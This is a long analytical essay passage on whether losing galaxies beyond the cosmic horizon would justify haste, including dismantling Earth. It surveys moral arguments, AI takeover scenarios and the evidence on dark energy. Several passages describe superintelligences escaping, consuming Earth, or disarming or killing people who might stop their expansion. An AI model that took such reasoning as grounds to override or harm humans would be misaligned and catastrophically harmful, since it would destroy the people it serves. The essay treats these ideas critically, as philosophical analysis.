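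Yudkowsky and Soares return to these arguments in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* page lists the questions the chapter answers, including why an AI wouldn't leave people alone in such a big universe. According to the page, the two central ideas are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

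Another page, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, includes a parable that Soares wrote in 2023. In it, engineers assure one another that their AI will have complex values when it becomes superintelligent and escapes. The AI burns every human and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently, and sets off at nearly the speed of light to take other stars apart, including some with inhabited planets. It then fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. The parable illustrates using the nearest resources first, but Soares doesn't estimate how much time the fuel on Earth would save.

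They call the extinction of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They also doubt that anything of value would replace it, because a superintelligence might not be conscious and, even if it were, would be unlikely to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Yet they care a great deal about distant galaxies. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they write that even if an AI kept some happy people in a terrarium, losing the rest of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day but to back off from it for now. Two of the writers most associated with the prediction would therefore accept a delay in reaching the galaxies.

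### Lives lost per second

The moral version of the argument starts from *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how many people could have lived on resources that nobody is using. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, and assumes that people could live as computer simulations.

- Stars in the supercluster: about 10¹³
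- Computing power that one star could support: about 10⁴² operations per second
- Computing power of a human brain: at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second
- Minds that could live at once: 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each simulated person lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so that is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also gives a figure for biological humans, which is more than 10¹³ lives a second if ten billion people live around each star.

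Bostrom counts unused starlight. He writes that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms", and his figures would be the same if no galaxy ever crossed the horizon. Beren (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, bases the argument on the horizon instead. If what people can achieve is proportional to the energy they can reach, then letting galaxies escape forfeits an immense amount. Beren puts the loss at roughly one galaxy a year, close to Ord's three, and calls it massive in absolute terms but not relative to the total. Both arguments count against delay, but they depend on different facts. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the galaxies would stay within reach, but their stars would still be burning unused.

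At Bostrom's higher rate, a delay of about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds loses eight billion lives, as many as there are people now alive. At the lower rate, it takes less than a thousandth of a second to lose that many. At that lower rate, a day's delay loses about 10¹⁸ lives, or a hundred million for each person on Earth. If taking Earth apart brought the settlement of the supercluster forward by a day, a simple count of lives would favour doing it.

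Bostrom argues that safety outweighs speed, and he doesn't discuss using up Earth. A post called *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* does consider that possibility. It imagines a superintelligence that does what its makers ask, which is to create as much human value as it can with all the energy within reach. Some of the resources it needs for a quick start are keeping people alive. Because each second of delay would lose so much value, it might use all of those resources for expansion, which would endanger people on Earth even though the AI was correctly aligned.

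The post also considers whether the AI could save people by uploading them, or copying their minds into computers. It would normally have to ask first, but by the higher of Bostrom's rates, it would lose the equivalent of everyone on Earth many times over before anyone could answer. The post suggests that the choice might be clear for total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of well-being regardless of who enjoys it, but it also calls the result abhorrent and leaves the dilemma open.

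A reader objected that if the present must always give way to a larger future, that future must give way in turn, and nobody ever enjoys the gains. The reply was that the sacrifices would have to end, because the reachable universe is finite and so is the time before its energy runs out. There might also be long gaps between sacrifices in which people could enjoy the gains. This answer avoids the paradox, but it implies that the people who benefit from using up Earth might later be sacrificed themselves.

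The count of lives depends on contestable assumptions about value. Bostrom says it holds for any view that doesn't count a person's welfare for less because many others are happy or because it comes later, and he thinks moderate departures matter little. The 

result changes greatly if only people who exist now or will exist anyway count. Bostrom points out that this view can also favor speed, since people alive today would have to survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. But the reason for hurrying is then to save those people, so killing them to save time would defeat the purpose.

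### Hedonium and the Milky Way

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom came closer to the question of what should happen to Earth when he considered a proposal to let a superintelligence work out what is morally right and then do it. If it discovered that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it might convert everything within reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom writes that "a likely consequence is that we all die", because running human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

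Bostrom was reluctant to accept this and proposed a compromise. Almost all of the accessible universe could become hedonium, except for a small preserve, "say, the Milky Way", where humans and other animals could live for billions of years. By the count he used, about a hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure, so the fraction lost would be negligible. He admitted that anyone who prefers this option doesn't always put morality first, but he thought they could still give it great weight.

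In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) doubts that sparing the Milky Way from conversion into hedonium is a small sacrifice. The plans with and without this exception differ only in what happens inside the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant to the choice between them. The choice might be between 10²⁴ beings who thrive in the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ who are even happier. If pleasure is what matters, choosing the smaller number would be worse than all the other immoral acts ever committed on Earth combined. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

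This is hard to answer for anyone with linear values. Häggström still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, though he says he doesn't know which option he would choose. He objects that the preference can't be presented as a small departure from that morality.

### Who endorses replacement, and on what grounds

Several people have defended replacing humans, or at least not objected to it. Shiller defends it at length, on the grounds that better beings could make better use of the planet. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked an audience to suppose that AIs had killed everyone, and to consider whether it would be so terrible if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life". The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Sutton. It also quotes a *New York Times* account in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, told Elon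 Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win.

Sutton, Page and Shiller do not appeal to urgency. Sutton and Page are discussing succession, and their reasons, like Shiller's, would be just as strong or weak if nothing were lost by waiting.

Other writers have worked out the better-use premise without recommending extinction. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* introduces the term "super-beneficiary" for a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If such beings were possible, people who wanted to maximise well-being would have a reason to give them resources that humans now use. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask whether people should accept replacement by something superior in every morally relevant respect if this meant all humans would die. They call the logic for accepting it sound, given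 that people should maximise moral value, and say they can't definitively reject it, though they favour keeping Earth as it is.

Two forum posts discuss urgency, but neither endorses the conclusion. One is the sacrifice dilemma. The other, *Is it possibly desirable for sentient ASI to exterminate humans?*, suggests that artificial superintelligence might be better than humans at avoiding astronomical waste. It argues that utilitarians who don't favour humans should therefore want such an AI to exterminate humanity as quickly as possible. The post states that this isn't approval and treats the conclusion as a puzzle for utilitarians.

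So some people state the moral claim in its urgent form, but none of these writers defends it. That might be because the conclusion is unattractive, or because few people have considered it. The claim might find supporters in time. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers, warns that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards a utilitarianism that can recommend eliminating humankind. But the warning comes from critics of that view, and leaning towards utilitarianism is very different from wanting to use up Earth to save time.

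### What a deadline adds

The argument that Earth's material could do more good in another form doesn't by itself establish when anyone should use it, since the material could still do that good in ten thousand years. Successors could begin with Mercury, the asteroids and other stars, and come to Earth last. By then its inhabitants might have moved away, or the successors might have decided that one planet wasn't worth the disturbance.

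With a deadline, the nearest resources come first because reaching distant ones takes time. Starting from Proxima Centauri would mean more than four years of travel before any work began, and that delay would lose about 13 galaxies. Under a deadline, a single day's delay would lose an agent about 10¹⁷ times as large a share of its resources as leaving Earth its sunlight forever.

The same applies to energy that would otherwise be plentiful. Beren estimates that launching trillions of 50-tonne probes would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years, and concludes that energy is no obstacle. That holds for an agent willing to wait, but at Ord's rate about 9,000 galaxies would become unreachable in three thousand years. The Sun's entire output would supply the same energy in about three years, so an agent that cared about every galaxy would want to use all of it immediately.

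The reply that space is large is somewhat weaker here, because avoiding even a tiny part of the universe can cause large losses elsewhere. Bostrom's preserve is an extreme case. The Milky Way is one of 20 billion galaxies within reach, but every probe has to start from inside it. Suppose humans reserved all of it for themselves and allowed only one small probe to leave and set up a launch site elsewhere. The nearest sizeable galaxy, the Large Magellanic Cloud, is about 160,000 light-years away, and almost half a million galaxies would move out of reach during the trip, even at nearly the speed of light. Bostrom doesn't propose any such ban, and a preserve that allowed launches would avoid nearly all of this loss.

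Earth is in a similar position only while an agent's industry is still confined to Earth. Once machines are working on Mercury or the asteroids, the material there is nearby too, so nearness no longer favors using Earth, where people live, over those places.

A deadline also means that successors could lose galaxies by replacing people in gentler ways, such as asking for consent and waiting for an answer, or letting everyone now alive live out their lives before touching the planet. If the launch had to wait for that, a century's delay would put about 300 galaxies out of reach. Someone with linear values would have to weigh that loss against letting people die of old age.

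## The case for patience and for sparing Earth

Ord asks whether the shrinking of the affectable universe means humanity should rush, and answers "Not really." The main reason is that a year's delay loses such a small share of the whole. Another is that matter has to be reached by a physical deadline but can be used at almost any time afterwards. Some people also doubt that filling other galaxies would be good at all.

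### What a year's delay has to buy

On Ord's figures, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or what people go on to do in each galaxy, by one part in five billion. A third of that improvement would be enough for probe speed, because the reachable volume grows as the cube of the speed. If engineers could raise a probe's sustained speed from 80% to 81% of light speed, it could reach nearly 4% more galaxies, which would make up for a delay of about 200 million years.

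Bostrom had already made a similar comparison for existential risk, the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. For a utilitarian who counts all future lives, reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's table suggests that this figure is conservative, since it would take about 50 million years to lose 1% of the galaxies and cancel out the gain. The break-even delay is longer if survival is in doubt, because losing galaxies matters only if somebody would have survived to reach them. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% increases the expected number of galaxies reached by 2%, enough to justify a delay of about 100 million years.

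According to an encyclopedia entry on Bostrom's argument, a decade's delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe would lose a thousandth, a million times as much. The entry draws on an estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who reasoned that a universe about ten billion years old is unlikely to be losing value much faster than one part in ten billion a year. His argument is rough but doesn't depend on dark energy.

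Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* challenges that conclusion, and *Better Futures*, also from Forethought, argues that a near-ideal future is fragile. If a surviving humanity could easily end up with a future far worse than the best available, a delay that improved its choices might be worth as much as one that prevented its extinction.

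An advocate of haste can reply that waiting doesn't automatically make anyone safer or wiser, and that it has dangers of its own. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity faced the same odds, its chance of dying out from natural disasters would be about one in a million each year, some 5,000 times the fraction of galaxies lost each year. That is a good reason for a civilisation confined to one planet to spread out. But settling a few places nearby would protect it from extinction by most natural disasters, without taking Earth apart.

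Putting safety before speed doesn't always favour humans, either. An AI with its own goals would try to reduce the risk that its plans fail. If it estimated a one-in-a-billion chance that people would stop its expansion, its expected loss from that risk would be as large as the loss from a five-year delay. It might then have a reason to disarm or kill people even if it was in no hurry to launch.

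### The long reflection

If each year of delay loses so little, a civilisation could take a great many years to decide what to do with the universe. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that once humanity is safe from existential risk, it should take its time to work out which future it wants, a period he calls the Long Reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the idea, calls the choice the most important humanity will ever make.

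The philosopher William MacAskill has imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. In *What We Owe the Future*, he also wants different societies to try different ways of living, with fairly free migration between them to show which ones people prefer. He suggests spending many centuries on this before anyone settles other stars.

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes proposals for a reflection lasting from centuries to perhaps a million years. At Ord's rate, 10,000 years of reflection would put about 30,000 galaxies out of reach, or two millionths of the total. A million years would put 0.02% out of reach. People would avoid irreversible decisions during the reflection, and taking apart the only planet they live on would be among the hardest to reverse.

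Hanson, an economist, doubts that anyone could run such a pause safely. Large changes usually come from many small choices that add up over decades, so a world government would have to intrude much further into people's lives to prevent irreversible change for centuries than to prevent a few specific catastrophes. People might grow used to a static world, and if ending the pause required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. This objection is serious even by Ord's own measure, because a one-in-a-million chance of the pause becoming permanent would be as bad as 5,000 years of delay.

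*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a different worry, that a static society might think less well. Businesses lose money and groups lose wars when they misunderstand the world. Without growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, and moral argument becomes a way of claiming a larger share. The evidence is mostly historical analogy, such as Japan's centuries of isolation, which, according to the essay, produced no great intellectual advance. It recommends reflecting during intergalactic expansion instead of before it.

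In a short forum post, Kao similarly asks why travellers couldn't reflect on the way, since the trip would take thousands of years or much longer. People at home could also keep thinking after a launch. If probes left at 80% of light speed and people on Earth then debated for 10,000 years, a radio message sent at the end would catch up with the probes about 40,000 light-years out, well before they reached the nearest sizeable galaxy. Even probes travelling at 99% of light speed would get the message about a million light-years out, less than halfway to Andromeda.

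This would require probes that reliably wait for instructions and obey them. A civilisation that hasn't settled its values might hesitate to send out self-copying machines in case it couldn't stop them. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned against committing too early, arguing that locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future could make permanent some errors that nobody can yet see. If the probes could be trusted, however, the long reflection would be a reason to spare Earth but not to delay the launch.

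### Whether an early start adds anything

Ord's later work questions whether getting ahead is worth anything even before the costs come in. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the future as a curve that shows how much value humanity produces each year until it comes to an end. Advancing all kinds of progress by a short time shifts the curve earlier, and the effect depends on whether the end date moves too:

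- If the end date stays fixed: gain ≈ (value per year at the end − value per year now) × time advanced
- If the end comes earlier by the same amount: gain ≈ −(value per year now) × time advanced

If progress comes a year earlier and humanity's end date stays fixed, humanity replaces a year at today's level with an extra one at the final level. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity just loses a year. An asteroid or the death of the Sun would come on a fixed date, but a war fought with a future weapon would come sooner if people invented the weapon sooner. Ord thinks the usual case for faster progress is incomplete because nobody knows which kind of ending to expect.

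This objection has less force against an early launch, because the event horizon is a fixed deadline. Ord also notes that if humanity's final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end date is fixed makes advancing progress worthwhile on average. By the same formula, an advocate of haste who expects an intergalactic civilisation to produce a billion times as much value per year as today's needs only a one-in-a-billion chance that the end date is fixed.

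However, Ord's calculation assumes that everything moves forward together. An agent that used up Earth to launch sooner would bring forward one technology and end whatever was going well on the planet. Ord suggests that advancing only some kinds of progress might be better, perhaps putting moral and institutional progress ahead of technology.

### Reaching matter and using it

Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, so once a civilisation has reached one, its matter will still be there long after the other groups have moved out of reach. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible should therefore expand early and then wait. They call the waiting aestivation, after the summer sleep of some animals, and suggest it might explain why astronomers see no aliens.

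The argument rests on Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

energy per bit = kT ln 2

Here k is a physical constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. Computers can avoid many erasures by working reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The natural place for the heat is the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the Big Bang. It is now at about 2.7 kelvin, and its temperature halves each time space doubles in scale. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a joule of energy will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it is today.

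Sandberg and colleagues accept that the practical gain would be smaller. At about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the cosmic background radiation will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects replace heat as the main limit on error correction. By then, the gain would be about 300 million-fold. Ord adds that hardware might not work reliably at such temperatures.

With the full gain, converting Earth's mass alone into energy could power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would today. The gain makes Earth's matter more valuable, but it does so for all other matter too, and it makes using any of it now a waste. People could stay on Earth for the billion years or so that it remains habitable, which is less than a thousandth of the wait. They would live on sunlight, so nearly all of the planet's mass would still be there afterward.

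The lost sunlight would matter little. Ord calculates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. If a civilisation could use that process, or another that extracts a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, it would lose little from the starlight that escaped before it arrived. This also weakens Bostrom's complaint about suns heating empty rooms, because nearly all of their energy would still be available later. However, nobody has shown how to extract it, and an agent that could use only starlight would have more reason to hurry.

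Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the idea that a civilisation can do more computing by waiting for a colder universe. They argue that erasing bits uses up negentropy, which is roughly the amount of disorder a system can still absorb, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. A civilisation with a hot object and a cold one could run an engine on the heat flowing between them and put the disorder into the cold one, without using the background radiation. Waiting would bring no benefit until the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such temperature difference.

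This is a strong objection to the 10³⁰ gain, but it doesn't make early use urgent. Bennett and colleagues say that a civilisation can do these erasures at any time, so the matter it already controls yields no more computation now than it would later. An agent can wait to use that matter whichever side is right.

Bennett and colleagues' conclusion is less reassuring about matter that nobody controls. Stars use up negentropy as they shine, and so do forests and cities that run on sunlight. They also find that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless. They hope that such a civilisation would preserve a few stars "as a grand public art project". An agent following their reasoning would have some reason to take Earth eventually, but Earth would add only a tiny amount to its permanent stock.

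Once enough probes have left for every galaxy within reach, the horizon is no longer a reason for an agent to use Earth. The agent might want to replace lost probes or send faster ones that could overtake the first, but by then it would have a working launcher and a swarm of collectors to power it. An advocate of haste can answer that reaching and using are not separate before the launch, because an agent has to use nearby matter to reach anything else. That is true, so the time pressure to use Earth lasts from when an agent takes control until its probes leave.

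### Whether the galaxies are worth having

Some agents would have little use for distant galaxies. If an agent wanted the answer to one enormous calculation, galaxies outside its own group would have to send in their results before expansion cut them off, in about 150 billion years. If computing takes less energy as the universe cools, Ord estimates that a billion galaxies working to that deadline might do only about as much as a single galaxy could do 500 billion years from now. Sandberg and colleagues likewise see little point in expanding far beyond a supercluster if the goal is knowledge shared across a whole civilisation. An advocate of haste would have to assume the agent wants something it can produce separately in each place, such as happy lives.

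Even then, not everybody thinks that creating happy lives is a reason to act. If the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist anyway, an empty galaxy drifting out of reach harms nobody. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculates that if nobody alive today could live to benefit from settling space, the main loss from sudden extinction on this view would be about 40 years of life per person, a terrible disaster but one on a similar scale to world poverty and disease.

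An advocate of haste can reply with Bostrom's point that some people alive today might survive to benefit. Future technology might turn extra resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, even though extra money now does little for somebody as rich as Bill Gates. This reply works only if radical life extension becomes possible and people keep benefiting from more resources, however many they already have.

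In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the interests of existing people and often favours moving quickly. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He leaves out the impersonal view, on which he had earlier put safety before speed. His reason for speed is to save people from ageing and disease, and the horizon plays no part in the argument.

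People who expect expansion to spread suffering would welcome a delay. If the average settled galaxy contained more misery than happiness, each galaxy that passed out of reach would be a gain. An advocate of haste can reply that future civilisations would have the means and the motive to prevent suffering, though nobody can be confident of that. A year's delay would put only one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so anyone with this worry could do far more good by changing what the probes carry or by preventing the launch.

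The philosopher David Thorstad questions the astronomical sums. According to *Space settlement and the time of perils*, he argues that the higher the risk of extinction, the less likely humanity is to have a long future to protect. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 years. Even light couldn't reach the nearest sizeable galaxy in that time, so the expected number of galaxies settled would be much smaller than the number within reach.

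The essay replies that settling space might end the dangerous period. One reason, which Ord gives, is that a civilisation with many independent settlements can survive the loss of some of them. This is probably the best argument for starting early, but it favours self-sufficient settlements close to home, and using up Earth first would be a strange way to protect humanity.

Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, accepts in principle a duty to settle space for humanity's survival, but denies that it is urgent. Schwartz argues that settlements won't be an effective safeguard for the foreseeable future and that scientific exploration should come first. An advocate of haste could answer that this argument applies to human colonies built with foreseeable technology and not to self-replicating probes.

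Other critics object when advocates of settlement say "we" to mean the whole species. Ćirković (2026) defends the usage in *We the Living* on the grounds that humankind really exists as a species. Anyone who wanted to sacrifice Earth for an earlier launch would have trouble using this defence, since nearly everyone included in that "we" lives here.

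## Whether the galaxies are really being lost

Whether three galaxies are really lost each year depends on how dark energy behaves over many billions of years to come, but astronomers can only measure its behavior so far. In the standard model, its density never changes. Since 2024, however, several analyses have found signs that it is weakening. If it weakened enough, no galaxy would pass out of reach for good.

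### Pressure, density and the horizon

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a parameter called w, its pressure divided by its energy density. Ordinary matter has almost no pressure, so its w is 0. Dark energy has negative pressure, and its density depends on the scale factor of space, a:

density ∝ a^(−3(1 + w))

If w is exactly −1, the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands. If w is higher, the density falls, and if w is lower, it rises.

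Once dark energy outweighs matter, each doubling of scale takes 2^(3(1 + w)/2) times as long as the one before, while light crosses the comoving grid half as fast. The distance that light covers on the grid therefore changes from one doubling to the next by a factor of

2^((1 + 3w)/2)

At w = −1 this factor is one half, so the distances light covers across the grid in successive doublings add up to a finite total, and there is a horizon. At w = −1/3 the factor is exactly 1, so light covers the same distance across the grid in every doubling and eventually reaches any galaxy.

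Ord distinguishes three cases. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are ever within reach, much as in the standard model. If w is above −1/3, the expansion slows down and there is no limit on how many galaxies can be reached. If w is below −1, the expansion ends in what cosmologists call the Big Rip. Dark energy grows denser until it tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, and distances become infinite on a particular date.

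Wherever there is a horizon, the share lost per year is still three divided by its radius in light-years, and only the radius changes. With today's mix of matter and dark energy, and a w that stays constant, the figures are roughly:

| w | Radius within reach (billion light-years) | Share lost per year | Galaxies lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 |
| −1 | 16.5 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 |
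| −0.9 | 19.4 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 |
| −2/3 | 33 | 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12 |
| −1/3 or above | unlimited | none | none |

If the horizon is more distant, a smaller share of the galaxies is lost each year but a larger number of them, because the horizon has a larger surface. Ord cites measurements that put w within about 10% of −1, which would limit the answer to the first three rows. But those measurements help little if w changes over time.

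### What the surveys have found

Most of the evidence for change comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light-years. DESI measures how large that spacing appears at different distances, which shows how space has expanded. According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), DESI's 2025 measurements cover redshifts from 0.295 to 2.33, or about 3.5 to 11 billion years ago.

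For more recent times, cosmologists rely on type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness whose faintness shows their distance. They combine both with the cosmic background radiation, which fixes the length of the early sound waves. The strength of the result has depended on which catalogue of supernovae they use. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, give these figures:

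| Supernova catalogue | With DESI's 2024 results | With DESI's 2025 results | After corrections to the supernovae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The σ figures measure how badly constant dark energy fits. If dark energy were constant and the error bars were right, chance would produce a 3σ mismatch about once in 370 tries and a 5σ mismatch, the usual standard for a discovery, about once in 1.7 million.

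The corrections brought the three catalogues into much closer agreement. For the Dark Energy Survey, researchers recalibrated the brightness measurements and replaced an approximate formula for dimming by dust with the exact one. For the other two, they re-estimated the masses of the galaxies where the stars exploded. Camilleri and colleagues then merged Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey's catalogue to make the largest set so far, 2,884 likely supernovae, and found a 3.3σ preference for changing dark energy. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers, gave only a weak preference. The supernovae alone are consistent with dark energy that doesn't change.

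Critics had suspected the supernova data from the start. *The DESI DR1/DR2 evidence for dynamical dark energy is biased* (2025) attributes the bias to nearby supernovae. Some critics objected that the difference in brightness between near and distant supernovae varied between catalogues, even for the same explosions. Defenders replied that better modelling explained most of this variation, and that the critics had left out corrections for supernovae too faint for a survey to detect.

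The evidence doesn't depend entirely on supernovae, though. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* reports that DESI and the background radiation alone gave 3.1σ in 2025. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, added the Dark Energy Survey's measurements of how galaxies cluster and how gravity distorts their images. All the data together gave 3.0σ, and leaving out the supernovae reduced this to 2.6σ. Whichever type of measurement they left out, the best fit still had w above −1 today and lower in the past.

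That pattern is a reason for caution, because the best fits have w crossing −1, and Abbott and colleagues note that standard single-field theories can't produce such a crossing. Camilleri and colleagues also find a 2.6σ preference for a rival explanation, slightly curved space with constant dark energy, under which the horizon would remain.

Experts disagree about how seriously to take the evidence that dark energy is fading. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The cosmologist George Efstathiou notes that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but says, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong."

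In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested, more radically, that the expansion wasn't accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm. The evidence for a change in dark energy is stronger, but still well short of a discovery.

### Why the fit can't be run forward

Most of these analyses describe dark energy with two numbers, its present w and a rate of change:

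w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Camilleri and colleagues find w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60. On this fit, w has risen steadily from −1.46 at the Big Bang, when the scale factor a was 0, to −0.86 today, when a is 1.

The straight-line formula for w is a convenient summary of the past, when 1 − a could only lie between 0 and 1, but no theory behind it justifies extending it into the future. If the line did continue on these numbers, w would pass −1/3 when space reached 1.9 times its present scale. The expansion would stop accelerating about ten billion years from now, dark energy would fade away, and no galaxy would be lost for good. But by about four times today's scale, the pressure of dark energy would exceed its energy density, and w would keep rising without limit.

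The date of the crossing also depends heavily on the data used. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists DESI's 2025 fit without supernovae as w₀ = −0.42 and wₐ = −1.75, with large uncertainties. If w followed that fit, it would pass −1/3 after space had expanded by only another 5%, in less than a billion years.

Other formulas describe the same past but predict a different future. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five of them and, with the recalibrated supernovae, found a preference of around 3σ for changing dark energy. In one, the Barboza–Alcaniz formula, w drifts back towards its present value in the far future. If that value is about −0.86, the expansion accelerates forever and the horizon remains.

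Better measurements will show only how dark energy has behaved so far. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) proposes using DESI to follow up supernovae found by the Rubin Observatory in Chile, to reach 5σ quickly. DESI and background radiation data alone would probably reach only 3.9σ. Even a 5σ result would show that dark energy has changed, but not whether it will settle down, fade away or become stronger again.

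### What a delay costs in each case

Without a horizon, delay makes a probe late but doesn't put any galaxy permanently out of reach. The delay grows as space expands, so if space expands tenfold during a journey, a light signal that leaves a year late arrives ten years late. An impatient agent might mind this, but an agent that cares only about the final total would have little reason to hurry.

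Ord points out that the final total might be finite anyway. Most matter may eventually decay, leaving a late traveller with scattered particles that take more energy to collect than they yield. Other civilisations might also have claimed the distant galaxies. In either case, the agent would again face a deadline, though perhaps a very remote one.

Slower expansion might also make extra galaxies unnecessary. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that in a universe whose expansion keeps slowing, life could hibernate for longer and longer periods and perform infinitely many calculations with a finite amount of energy. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* sets out the main objection, that erasing old information uses energy, so even a hibernating civilisation might have only a finite number of thoughts. Ord thinks the scheme may just be possible if w is above −1/3. If the scheme works, an agent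 that wants to compute as much as possible could do an unlimited amount of computation with the matter it already has.

With w fixed at −1.1, a Big Rip would come about 115 billion years from now. In the near term, the share of galaxies lost each year would be only slightly higher than in the standard model. The Big Rip would have a bigger effect on plans for using the matter afterwards, because a civilisation that tried to wait hundreds of billions of years for a colder universe would be torn apart first.

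Schilling also mentions a remote possibility outside Ord's three cases, a Big Crunch in which the expansion reverses and the universe collapses. The collapse would also set a deadline, but its date would depend on how dark energy behaved in the meantime.

### Weighing the loss under uncertainty

An agent unsure which future it faces can multiply the loss in each by its probability. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to the standard model and a 50% chance to a future with no horizon and no other deadline. As a share of today's affectable universe, its expected loss from a year's delay is

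0.5 × (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁰

If there is a 50% chance that the horizon exists, each year of delay loses one and a half galaxies on average, or about one part in 11 billion. A century's delay would lose 150 galaxies on average instead of 300. Even an agent 99% sure that there was no horizon would expect to lose a galaxy about every 33 years, which would still be a reason to hurry if it placed no value on humans. For anyone weighing the loss against something else, the expected loss shrinks only in proportion to the doubt about dark energy, and halving a loss this small is unlikely to change the decision.

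The calculation becomes much harder for an agent that wants to maximise the expected number of galaxies it reaches. If it has any chance of reaching infinitely many, the expected number is infinite whether it leaves today or in a million years, so it can't choose between the two plans by comparing totals. It could instead compare them galaxy by galaxy. Without a horizon or any other deadline, an agent that leaves later still reaches every galaxy it would have reached by leaving today, so the delay loses none. The zero in the sum above relies on this comparison.

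A reach that is enormous but finite has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose dark energy vanished today, and galaxies remained worth reaching until the universe was a trillion times its present age. Light leaving now could reach galaxies that are currently up to roughly 500 trillion light-years away before that deadline. A year's delay would lose a share of them about 30,000 times smaller than in the standard model, but that share would still be nearly three billion galaxies, because the outermost light-year of such a large sphere would hold that many. An agent with linear values that gave this future a one-in-a-million chance would therefore expect to lose nearly 3,000 galaxies per year of delay from this possibility alone, far more than are lost beyond the event horizon in the standard model.

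Doubts about the horizon therefore make delay less harmful for an agent that cares about the fraction it loses, but could make it more so for one that cares about the number of galaxies. The second result is fragile because it depends on a tiny probability of a future that nobody has much evidence about, and on most of the volume in that future being unclaimed.

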